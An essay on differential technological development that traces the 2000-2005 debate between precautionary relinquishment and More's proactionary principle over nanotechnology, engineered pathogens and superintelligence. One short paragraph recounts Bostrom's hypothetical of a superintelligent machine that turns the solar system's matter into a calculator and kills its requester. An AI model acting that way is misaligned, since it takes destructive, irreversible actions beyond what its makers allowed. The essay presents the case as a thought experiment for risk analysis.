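# Differential technological development as a third path between precaution and proaction

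## The argument over dangerous technologies around 2000

Differential technological development is the proposal that societies should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the technologies that protect against them, so that the protection arrives first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *Existential Risks* (2002). People often describe it as a middle way between precaution, the view that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing a serious harm, and proaction, the view that people should be free to innovate unless someone can make the case for stopping them.

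Bostrom was writing in the middle of a dispute that began in 2000 and lasted about five years. Much of it concerned machines that nobody had built, and it took place mostly in the United States, in magazines, mailing lists, a law review and small conferences.

### The technologies

Molecular nanotechnology, which means manufacturing that places atoms and molecules one at a time to control a product's exact structure, got the most attention. The physicist Richard Feynman suggested something similar in a 1959 talk, and K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler's central device was the assembler, a factory smaller than a living cell. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle 2004) reprints his description of a box containing a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, a coded tape directs its movements,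 and each molecule bonds to the growing object on contact.

An assembler with the right tape, and with machinery to process raw chemicals, could build another assembler. Drexler worked out how fast. Take a replicator of one billion atoms that places a million atoms a second: it finishes a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If only the original machine did any copying, there would be 36 new ones after ten hours. But the copies make copies too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36 doublings, and 2^36 is a little over 68 billion. In less than a day, Drexler reckoned, the machines would weigh a ton. (The sum assumes that they never run short of chemicals or energy.)

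The worst fear was "gray goo", the nanotechnologists' nickname for a replicator that could feed on whatever it found outdoors and turn living things into more of itself. Such a replicator would be hard to make. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, whose analysis Freitas and Merkle quote, listed what a single tiny machine would need: a way to move, a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light, a complete set of blueprints and a computer to read them, a metabolism to break down random chemicals, and a way to build with the results. The center concluded that nobody would build one by accident, though no law of physics seemed to prevent someone from building one on purpose.

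Bostrom had a similar worry. In his rough ranking of the ways humanity could suddenly go extinct, deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and an accident with it came sixth. Engineers could guard against accidents, for instance by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. Deliberate misuse was harder to deal with, because a destructive replicator looked considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against one. Bostrom therefore expected a "period of vulnerability" between the arrival of the weapon and the deployment of an adequate defence.

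People also disagreed about how seriously to take any of this. Paul Lin-Easton (2001), in *It's Time for the Environmentalists to Think Small--Real Small*, reported that some scientists thought assemblers were impossible and called the people working on them a "lunatic fringe". Drexler never conceded that assemblers were impossible, but he later changed his position on grey goo. By 2004 the favoured design was a desktop factory whose nanoscale parts would be inert outside it, and Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called runaway replicators "an obsolete distraction" from what people might choose to do with the technology.

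Viruses already replicate themselves, so nobody had to ask whether engineered pathogens could. The alarming case in early 2001 was a strain of mousepox that Australian researchers had produced while trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control. It killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The strain does not affect people, but Bostrom noted a suspicion that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier, and the researchers had quickly published their work in the open literature.

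Superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field, was the most speculative of the three. In Bostrom's example, a machine's makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The makers mistakenly let a means (more computing power) become the machine's overriding goal.

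In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) identified self-replication as the feature that linked these fears. A bomb goes off once, "but one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials, guarded information and, usually, a government, whereas Joy expected the new technologies to need only knowledge, and companies were developing them for sale. A mistake in one laboratory, or one person with a grudge, might therefore cause a release that kept growing and that nobody could reverse. Superintelligence fits this pattern less well than the other technologies. Joy did imagine robots copying themselves, but the machine in Bostrom's example prevails because it is cleverer than everyone else, and would do so even if there were only one of it.

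### Existential risk

Bostrom wanted a term to set such dangers apart from ordinary disasters, and defined it by two measures, scope and intensity. Scope is whether a risk threatens one person, a local group, or all of humanity and its successors. Intensity is how badly it affects each of them. Victims can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it. A terminal harm kills them, or permanently cripples them in a way that radically reduces the life they could have had. The three levels of scope and two of intensity combine to give six kinds of risk.

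| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. Bostrom defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom added that calling such disasters "endurable" does not mean they are acceptable.

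Under the second half of the definition, humanity can suffer an existential disaster without dying out, if something closes off its future for good. Bostrom's examples include a world government that permanently stops technological progress, and technological arrest, where the difficulties prove too great for people ever to get any further. On this definition, a permanent halt to advanced technology is itself an existential disaster, so it cannot be the safe choice.

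Whether that framing is fair depends on what "potential" means. Bostrom had in mind a "posthuman" civilisation of technologically enhanced people with much longer lives and greater abilities. A reader who does not want that future can agree that extinction would be a catastrophe and still be untroubled by the prospect of a halt. *Existential Risks* has had many successors, and *Democratising Risk*, a later critique of the field, objects that the field's abstract definitions often hide moral and empirical assumptions. The word "potential" looks like a good example.

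Bostrom's third measure was probability, by which he meant the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but they did not yet know that, so Bostrom counts the test as the first human-made existential risk. He thought it misguided to put the combined probability of all existential risks below 25%, and Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least 30% for human extinction. Both figures are considered opinions, because there is no record of past cases to base them on and there could not be one.

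Societies learned to handle fires, epidemics, car crashes and industrial accidents by going through many of them, working out the causes and changing the rules. Bostrom pointed out that this trial and error fails for existential disasters, because the first one would leave nobody to learn from it. Institutions and instincts that developed around survivable dangers may be no guide, and people find it hard to fear properly what they have never seen. Markets will also tend to supply too little protection, because everyone benefits when such a risk falls, whether or not they paid to reduce it. Bostrom concluded that societies have to foresee these dangers and act before the first case, and accept the moral and economic costs of doing so.

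This reasoning holds for a disaster that strikes at full scale the first time, but not all disasters would. Bostrom allowed that people can learn something about large asteroid impacts from small ones, and they would presumably learn a good deal from an engineered virus that escaped and killed thousands. Foresight can also be wrong, so people who act before the first case will sometimes guard against a danger that would never have occurred. Drexler, who raised the alarm about gray goo in 1986, had set that scenario aside by 2004.

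### The people and institutions

Many of the participants in the argument knew one another. Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology (Foresight Institute, *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*, 2004). The institute ran conferences and published voluntary safety guidelines for researchers. According to Freitas and Merkle, its members had spent much of the 1990s discussing regulation before the guidelines were published. Joy had spoken at the first Foresight conference in 1989 and, according to Lin-Easton, helped to revise the guidelines.

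The Extropians overlapped with this group. They were a branch of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Max More co-founded their organisation, the Extropy Institute, and supplied much of their philosophy. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) defines the coined term "extropy" as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. Bostrom, then at Yale, was also a transhumanist and had co-written the movement's list of frequently asked questions. So two of the three positions came from people who wanted the new technologies and expected great benefits from them.

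Environmental lawyers had the most experience with precaution but were mostly absent from the debate. International agreements already applied the precautionary principle to biotechnology, hazardous waste, climate change and the ozone layer. Lin-Easton, who had just finished law school in Hawaii, wrote to colleagues that nanotechnology might be the next field it applied to and that hardly any of them had noticed. Pat Mooney, one of the few environmental campaigners who had, complained that people thought the idea was crazy, as they had with biotechnology in the 1970s. Lin-Easton feared a repeat of what happened with biotechnology. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to write their own rules for recombinant DNA research, tried to keep the public out of the process, and were mistrusted as a result.

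### Permitting or banning

Joy's essay did the most to turn the subject into a yes-or-no question. It ended by calling for "relinquishment", meaning limits on developing technologies that are too dangerous and on pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Joy's position as co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems made the criticism newsworthy. John Markoff (2000) introduced Joy to newspaper readers as "an unlikely prophet" who had broken with an optimistic industry.

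Joy's opponents then made the choice starker than Joy had. The Extropy Institute's press release *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) claimed that Joy simply "says 'no'" to genetic engineering, nanotechnology, robotics and artificial intelligence, and would have humanity give up its future. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil answered that the technologies were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and oversight. On the Extropians' mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, granted that the threats were "more or less real" but dismissed the remedies as unworkable.

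Lin-Easton discussed the same choice in legal terms. Some versions of the precautionary principle require decision-makers to consider taking no action, and Lin-Easton classed relinquishment as the strict application of the principle. Some nanotechnologists called relinquishment "eco-fascism".

People who knew the subject well often proposed something in between. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium, but only on machines that could forage and replicate on their own outside the laboratory. Drexler had never thought a general halt possible. According to Foresight International's review, *Engines of Creation* argues that competition drives technology forward whatever anyone wants, so people should try to steer it in safer directions. Joy also changed his position. Freitas and Merkle record that by late 2003 he was saying that the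 technologies would not stop themselves and that the task was to "give the good guys a head start".

### The order of events

Joy's essay appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. More's reply was posted on the Extropy Institute's website on 7 May, the press release followed on 18 May, and Kurzweil's rebuttal came out in October. In April 2001 Bostrom spoke on extinction risks at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto, and afterwards posted an expanded text for comment. In a notice titled *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper. Bostrom thanked Joy, among others, for discussions. Lin-Easton's article came out that autumn, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published Bostrom's paper in 2002.

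The proactionary principle came later. It took shape at the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit in February 2004, according to *The Proactionary Principle*, a post on the longevity research blog Fight Aging!, and More published a fuller statement in 2005. By then, Bostrom's proposal to change the order of technologies had been in print for at least two years. The label "third path" fits the proposal in hindsight, but Bostrom cannot have meant it as a compromise between precaution and a principle that More had yet to formulate. The enthusiasm behind that principle was, however, already evident in the replies to Joy.

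When Bostrom called in 2002 for a "proactive approach" to existential risk, he meant foresight and a willingness to take costly preventive action, which is close to what More's proactionary principle was written to resist, despite the similar name. Not everyone places Bostrom between precaution and proaction. In a 2015 essay for the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, the sociologist Steve Fuller complained that Bostrom treats risk as a threat and never as an opportunity, and called this outlook "precautionary rather than proactionary".

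## The case for precaution and relinquishment

### The two standard wordings

Officials used to wait for scientific proof that an activity did damage before acting against it. Ahteensuu (2008), in *In Dubio Pro Natura?*, contrasts precaution with this "trial and error" approach to environmental risk. Asbestos is a common example of how the approach failed. By the time scientists had firmly linked it to lung disease, it was too late to prevent much of the harm.

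The precautionary principle has many versions, but two are quoted far more than the rest. Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, it holds that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off cost-effective prevention. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the other in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They called for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically".

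Philosophers usually break statements of the precautionary principle into three parts, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*: how bad the harm must be, how much people must know about it, and what they should then do. The Wingspread group added a rule about who bears the burden of proof.

| | Rio Declaration (1992) | Wingspread Statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
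| Harm | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Knowledge | Short of full scientific certainty | Cause and effect not fully established |
| Remedy | Cost-effective measures, without delay | Precautionary measures, chosen openly after a look at every alternative, including no action |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |

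The Rio wording rules out only one excuse for delay, so a government can honour it and still do nothing if it has another reason. The Wingspread wording covers lesser harms and calls for action, but Turner and Hartzell objected in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) that it doesn't specify who pays for the precaution, what counts as a threat, or how much precaution is too much.

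The most troublesome part of the precautionary principle is that it places the burden of proof on developers. Critics say that nobody can prove a negative, and one critic cited in *Understanding the Precautionary Principle and Its Threat to Human Welfare* (Burnett, 2009) compares the demand to asking people to prove that they are not witches. That would be a good objection if the standard were absolute certainty, but most defenders want developers to show that a product is safe to some agreed standard. Drug makers have long had to test medicines before selling them, as Burnett acknowledges. Placing the burden on developers also gives them a reason to look for hazards, which they may prefer not to do if a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

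Precaution works best when there is something safer to switch to. *The Rise of the Precautionary Principle* (Myers, 2004), a sympathetic account, describes a campaign in Denton, Texas, against an air permit that would have let a copper wire factory emit lead. The campaigners pointed out that a safer process existed, refused to argue about how much lead is dangerous, and won. People worried about self-replicating machines have no equally obvious substitute to offer, which is partly why the argument over these machines turned to giving technologies up.

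### Joy's argument

Joy based the case for relinquishment on self-replication and on the prospect that knowledge alone would be enough to cause a disaster, which Joy called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The case did not depend on a general rule about uncertainty.

People can copy knowledge freely, so the danger could come from a small group or a single person. Joy's example was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people in a 17-year campaign and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

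Joy also thought the breakthrough to self-replication might come with little warning, as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal had. He saw no reason to expect a last step as large and difficult as the one the Manhattan Project faced before it had a working bomb. On this view, people should act before the discovery, because nobody can recall an idea once it is out.

Joy then considered two alternatives to relinquishment, colonising space and building defences, and rejected both, leaving relinquishment as the only option. He argued that colonising space would leave most people behind, and that the danger might follow the colonists anyway. Drexler had proposed a defence in the form of a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it could develop an autoimmune disorder and attack the biosphere. He added that shields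 against engineered organisms and robots would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop.

The argument works by elimination, so it depends on the case against shields, which is weak. The autoimmune problem is a fair worry about Drexler's design, but Joy extends it to genetics and robotics in two sentences, without examples. A vaccine is a shield against a pathogen, and it is hard to believe that making one is always as dangerous as the disease.

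Joy's evidence that relinquishment can work came from biological weapons. The United States had stopped developing them unilaterally and without preconditions. As Joy explained it, the weapons would take an enormous effort to create but would be easy to copy afterwards, so a country that developed them would be doing the hard part for its enemies. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. (How well such bans have held is a question for a later section.)

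Joy admitted that compliance would be harder to check than it had been for nuclear weapons. Military and civilian nuclear work had been reasonably easy to tell apart, and inspectors could detect tests and measure radioactivity. The new technologies had no such division, and companies were developing them for profit. Joy therefore wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", online as well as in laboratories. People would lose some privacy and freedom of action, and companies would need new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would have to take something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

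If one person with the right knowledge can cause a catastrophe, relinquishment is urgent but also hard to enforce, because inspectors have to find every such person. This is presumably why Joy wanted to limit knowledge as well as devices, since frontier research still needs laboratories that inspectors can visit. Opponents doubted that even this would work. Lin-Easton reports their view that illegal research would be easy to hide and that a ban would give the advantage to governments that ignored it. The law professor Glenn Reynolds argued that strict limits would only prolong a law-abiding country's vulnerability.

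### The defence from maximin

Neither the Rio wording nor Joy's essay explains why a possible disaster should outweigh large benefits when nobody knows how likely either is. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered an explanation in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), using maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best.

Maximin is far too cautious to use as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two policies. One yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly; the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is more than 5. But if there is a 99% chance that things will go well, the first policy is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9, so choosing the first looks absurd.

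Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or only very unreliably.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic and not merely conceivable.

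Buying insurance is Gardiner's everyday example. The premium is a small, certain loss, and it rules out a ruinous one.

Climate change is his main example. In an earlier article, Gardiner (2004) argued that cost-benefit figures for the distant future are unreliable, which bears on the first condition, and that cutting emissions is affordable, which bears on the second. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's point that if Americans permanently lost 2% of national income, their income per head would double by 2062 instead of 2060. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, think this makes the choice look too easy. They argue that nobody knows in enough detail how a decarbonised world energy system would work, and that the measures needed to build one may also carry catastrophic risks. If both options could end in catastrophe,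 a rule for choosing between a modest cost and a catastrophe does not help much.

Another objection to *A Core Precautionary Principle* is that no single rule is enough. *There is no core to precaution* gives the example of navigators, who take several kinds of precautions that cannot be ranked on one scale from weak to strong.

Even among formal rules, it is not always clear which one is cautious. Suppose that a lake is dying and scientists disagree about why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and in every case it will harm animals that drink the water. Suppose also that the death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to animals −5. The worst result of treatment is −17 (a dead lake and harmed animals), against −12 for doing nothing, so under maximin the lake should be left alone. Minimax regret also counts missed benefits, because it is based on how much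 worse an action could turn out than the best alternative in the same circumstances. Treating the lake could turn out at most 5 points worse, and leaving it alone could turn out 7 points worse, so under minimax regret the lake should be treated.

Relinquishment meets Gardiner's conditions only in part. The probabilities are unknown, and the destruction of the biosphere is unacceptable. Whether the threat is realistic was in dispute, since some scientists thought that nobody could build an assembler. Joy and his opponents disagreed most about the second condition, that people care little about gains above the minimum. Joy argued for something like it, saying that people's material needs have a limit and that near-immortality is not the only utopia worth wanting. Someone who hopes that these technologies will end ageing and poverty cares a great deal about such gains, and so will not accept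 maximin here.

Another difficulty is that maximin compares worst cases, and the worst case under a ban is that someone builds the weapon in secret. If that would be as bad as the worst case without a ban, the two options tie. An advocate of relinquishment must then either assume that the ban would be effective or bring back the probabilities that maximin was supposed to do without. Bostrom rejected maximin for different reasons, which are discussed with his own rule.

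### Sunstein's objection

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form "leads in no direction at all". The strong form requires regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But every course of action creates some such risk, and so does doing nothing. Taken literally, the principle forbids both approving a new drug, which exposes patients to side effects, and withholding it, which leaves them ill.

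Sunstein argued that people find the precautionary principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains. They also assume that nature is benign, dwell on dangers that come easily to mind, pay too little attention to how likely these are, and overlook the side effects of regulation. Some of this plausibly applies to the argument about nanotechnology, because Drexler's picture of runaway replicators is hard to forget, while nobody can identify the patients who will die because a treatment was never invented.

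Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacked a version of it that hardly anyone holds. The economist Alan Randall, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replied that Sunstein tacitly assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. The Rio wording applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and in many historical cases the risks were very unequal. Restricting asbestos earlier would have had some drawbacks, but far smaller ones than the harm the delay caused.

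The philosopher Daniel Steel added a consistency test. A version of the precautionary principle may recommend a precaution only if that version does not also forbid the precaution. Among the precautions that pass, one should choose the least burdensome. If a version requires so little evidence that it forbids everything, one should raise the standard of evidence until the version gives usable advice.

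Sunstein also called the milder versions of the precautionary principle trivial, arguing that everyone already agrees that a lack of absolute proof is no reason for inaction. The historical record contradicts him, because opponents of regulation have repeatedly used the lack of proof to argue for inaction. In 2001, the European Environment Agency reviewed cases including asbestos, radiation and mad cow disease. Myers reports that it found misplaced certainty about the absence of harm had played a key role in delaying prevention.

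A more technical objection comes from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who argued in 2006 that any serious precautionary decision rule conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Randall answered that Peterson had assumed people could list every outcome and compare likelihoods, when precaution is meant for cases where they cannot. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to cases of deep uncertainty and to values that cannot be compared, so Randall's answer no longer resolves the objection.

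The defenders of precaution have the stronger argument about paralysis, though. Sunstein later proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic harm, so the disagreement is now largely about which version to use. Relinquishment may still fail Steel's test. If a ban could itself lead to catastrophe by leaving the technology to the least scrupulous developers, then a principle that forbids risking catastrophe would forbid the ban too. Whether relinquishment passes depends on how credible that threat is, which Sunstein's logical argument cannot settle.

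### Strict and active forms

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had explained this problem for its own field in January 2003. *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2003), by the center's executive director, distinguished a strict form of the principle, which requires inaction whenever action might pose a risk, from an active form, which calls on people to look for less risky alternatives and take responsibility for the remaining risks. Treder counted the Rio wording as active.

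The strict form has some basis in real positions. Treder quoted the biologist Mae-Wan Ho, who wanted developers of genetically modified crops to prove them safe "beyond reasonable doubt". The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature comes closer still, suggesting that where the potential harms of activities are not fully understood, "the activities should not proceed".

Treder rejected the strict form of the precautionary principle because it ignores the risks of inaction, and he named three such risks. Without the technology, the world might be unable to solve some of its pressing problems. If responsible people held back, less responsible ones might develop and use the technology. And people who had never studied it would be badly prepared when someone misused it.

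Treder also thought that a permanent worldwide ban could not be enforced. The necessary skills were developing in biology, electronics, materials science and medicine for legitimate reasons, and no country would risk letting a rival get there first. Delay was possible, but somebody would eventually succeed. The center therefore listed any prohibition that would require violating human rights as a danger, alongside arms races, gray goo and social upheaval. The safest course it could find was a single worldwide development programme whose products would be widely available under restrictions. Treder promised to retract the proposal publicly if anyone found a fundamental flaw in it.

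This is a kind of middle course, since it rejects both a ban and a free-for-all. Other precautionary proposals came closer to Bostrom's. According to Lin-Easton, most plans for regulating nanotechnology would have restricted dangerous research until safety systems existed and left other research fairly free. Drexler had written that the main purpose of regulation was to "buy time" for protective machines. Such regulation would slow one technology so that another could overtake it. Lin-Easton discussed this approach as a form of precaution in 2001, a year before Bostrom's paper appeared in a journal.

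But the active form, as Treder stated it, does not include this idea. Under it, people considering a risky activity should look for a safer way of doing it, as the campaigners in Denton did. The principle does not cover which of two technologies a government should put first, or call for spending on a defence against a weapon nobody has built yet. Treder comes closer with the third risk, which presents understanding the technology as a protection against its misuse, but the paper does not state a general rule.

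The single programme also requires more restraint than it first appears to, because somebody has to stop all the others, including military ones, and the center had just said that a permanent ban was unenforceable. Stopping other programmes might be easier than enforcing a ban, because people who can already get the products have less reason to develop the technology themselves. Armed forces would still have a reason, since they would not want to depend on a programme that someone else controlled.

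## The case for proaction

Joy's opponents raised many objections to relinquishment in 2000, but they had no rule to set against the precautionary principle. Max More proposed one, the proactionary principle, in 2004.

### The Vital Progress Summit

The Extropy Institute held its Vital Progress Summit online from 15 to 29 February 2004 in response to *Beyond Therapy*, a report in which the US President's Council on Bioethics expressed wariness about using medicine to improve healthy people. According to a press release on Nanotechnology Now, the organisers wanted a statement to counter the report and a concise response to how people were using the precautionary principle. The keynote contributors included Kurzweil, Freitas, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute and Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing.

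The proactionary principle came out of a dispute about medicine and human enhancement. Delay in medicine has obvious victims, so it is natural to count the harm it does. Runaway replicators also came up in Kurzweil's keynote, but they were not the reason for the meeting.

Drawing on the discussions, More wrote a first version with seven components, and Fight Aging! reported it in May of that year. In July 2005 he said the principle had nine components but listed ten. The version he posted to the institute's mailing list on 8 November 2005, which he called almost final, also has ten. His March 2008 revision changed little, though he added that any restriction should be as narrow as it can be while still working. He also summarized the principle in one sentence: "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open."

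### The ten components

The November 2005 version starts from the claim that freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". Its components are:

1. **Guard the freedom to innovate.** Whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof.
2. **Use objective methods.** Rely on science and not on emotional reactions, disclose how the forecasts were made, and have someone argue the opposite case.
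3. **Be comprehensive.** Consider every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and estimate what people would lose by abandoning the technology.
4. **Be open.** Take account of everyone the decision may affect, and let them contribute.
5. **Simplify.** Use methods no more complex than necessary.
6. **Prioritise and triage.** Deal with some kinds of threat before others.
7. **Apply measures proportionally.** Restrict an activity only if its possible impact is both probable enough and severe enough.
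8. **Respect trade-offs.** People have different values, so let them make their own choices where that is feasible.
9. **Treat symmetrically.** Judge technological risks on the same basis as natural ones.
10. **Renew and refresh.** Arrange in advance to reconsider the decision.

A defender of precaution could accept about half of this list. Hardly anyone, for example, favours secret forecasts or needless complexity. The main disagreements with precaution are in the first, sixth, seventh and ninth components.

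On the burden of proof, More complained that the precautionary principle works like a preliminary injunction that no court has granted. He preferred the common law, under which people are liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. Innovators go ahead and compensate people or repair the damage if something goes wrong. This is sensible when the damage is limited and the person who caused it can pay. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after an existential disaster.

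The proportionality component allows restrictions on an activity to be considered only if its possible harm has both "significant probability and severity". A disaster that would kill everyone but probably won't happen may therefore fail the probability test, though More gave no figure for "significant". If an activity meets both tests but also has benefits, officials should discount the harm according to how easily people could adapt to it.

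Treating natural and technological risks equally is meant to counter the habit of trusting whatever is natural. More (2006), in a paper on nanotechnology policy, gave the example of gene-spliced crops, which get far more scrutiny than traditional ones, even though some natural fertilisers cause run-off that engineered crops can reduce. He had earlier cited the biochemist Bruce Ames, who found that almost all the dangerous chemicals people are exposed to occur naturally. The point is fair, but the same standard can give different estimates for different risks. Humanity has survived natural hazards for a very long time, so they are unlikely to wipe it out in any given century, but a new technology has no such record.

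### The cost of restriction

More's best argument is that regulators have little reason to notice some of the harm they cause. They can approve something harmful, which More calls a Type I error, or block something beneficial, a Type II error. A Type I error makes front-page news, and officials may lose their jobs over it. When a regulator blocks a beneficial drug, the patients who would have benefited never learn that the drug existed, and Congress holds no hearings. Regulators therefore lean towards blocking things, whether or not they mean to.

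More's example of a Type I error is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, but he has the facts wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration didn't approve the drug during the years it was causing those defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up the application, and President Kennedy gave her a medal for it. This supports More's point about incentives, since it's hard to imagine a president giving an official a medal for approving a drug quickly. It also shows that caution sometimes prevents the harm its defenders say it prevents.

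More thought that restricting technology did great harm. Restrictions that slow the economy lower living standards, he argued, and people in richer countries tend to be healthier. He also said that if earlier generations had applied the precautionary principle widely, there would have been no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. In his 2000 reply to Joy, More described ageing and death as the "serial extinction of humanity", which he said people overlook because the deaths happen one at a time. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he made a similar argument in a January debate with Yudkowsky, saying that failing to use advanced AI is itself a risk because everyone now alive is dying of old age and AI could help.

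Precaution also limits what people can learn about a technology. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whom Reason quotes, called the precautionary approach "trial without error." If people may do nothing until they know how it will turn out, they cannot find out. The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, uses cars as an example. Early testers worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, but the worst effects, such as pollution and long commutes, came from having millions of cars. No test of a single car would have revealed them. Kelly concluded that people should try out a new technology at once, keep testing it for as long as it exists, and find a better use for it if it does harm.

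The argument about incentives is convincing, and accepting it doesn't require enthusiasm for technology. It is harder to establish how much harm precaution does. Chlorine and electricity are good examples against a rule that forbids anything possibly harmful, but the milder Rio wording probably wouldn't have stopped either. The largest harm More attributes to precaution is delay in curing ageing. About 55 million people die each year, so even a short delay to a technology that would prevent most of those deaths would be terrible. But in 2005 a cure for ageing was as hypothetical as gray goo. More gave hypothetical dangers low priority, and he should have treated hypothetical benefits the same way.

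### A machine nobody has built

The self-replicating machine is a hard case for the proactionary principle. Suppose that nobody has yet built a replicator that could live outdoors, and some people want to restrict research on one. The principle requires them to prove their case. They can easily show that the harm would be severe, since a replicator that consumed the biosphere would kill everyone. It is harder to show how probable that harm is, because there are no past cases to count and scientists disagreed about whether such a machine was possible. On a strict reading of the proportionality component, the proposed restriction fails for lack of evidence about probability.

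The triage component contains five criteria:

- threats to humans and other intelligent life come before threats to other species;
- non-lethal threats to human health come before threats to the environment alone;
- immediate threats come before distant ones;
- known and proven threats come before hypothetical ones;
- the best measure is the one with the highest expected value, which means favouring more certain threats over less certain ones, and irreversible harms over passing ones.

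The replicator ranks low on most of these criteria because it is distant, hypothetical and uncertain. Malaria would rank well above it. But no harm is more irreversible than extinction, so the last criterion counts both for and against giving the replicator priority.

In a hypothetical comparison, one programme would prevent a disease that is sure to kill 100,000 people over the next decade, and another would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that replicators kill all 6.5 billion people alive in 2005. The second programme would save 650,000 lives on average, so it has the higher expected value, although its benefit is less certain. If the chance is only one in a million, the average falls to 6,500 and the disease should come first. The choice therefore depends on a probability that nobody could estimate to within a factor of a hundred.

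More did not explain how to settle such conflicts. If he meant the criteria as a ranking, irreversibility comes last, and the replicator would be addressed only after higher-ranked dangers. If he meant people to weigh the criteria together, he gave no weights. On a more generous reading, triage only sets the order in which dangers are addressed when resources are short, as in a hospital, so a low-ranked danger would still get some attention once the urgent ones were under control. That reading fits the wording, which is about choosing among measures to reduce side effects, but low-ranked dangers would still be neglected if there were always urgent ones.

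Reconsidering the decision later would not help much either. Drexler's replicators double about every 17 minutes, so they would get out of control in an afternoon, years before officials were scheduled to review the decision. Kelly's advice has a similar weakness, since a replicator common enough to show its side effects would already have done the damage.

In his 2006 paper, which came from a lecture he gave at a Vermont workshop in July 2005, More acknowledged that the risks of nanotechnology ranged from minor ones to "huge world-eating problems" and that human brains cope badly with extremely rare events. But he did not apply the triage rule to a replicator. He spent most of the paper on the flaws of regulation and on better ways to make decisions, such as appointing a devil's advocate and using tested forecasting methods. He found the enforcement that Joy wanted terrifying. He also pointed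 out that regulation would do least where the danger was greatest, because no terrorist would submit a weapon to a government agency for approval.

Instead of restrictions, he suggested industry standards, self-regulation, public report cards on companies, and pressure from ethical investment funds. But his objection to restrictions, that terrorists would ignore them, applies to all of these too.

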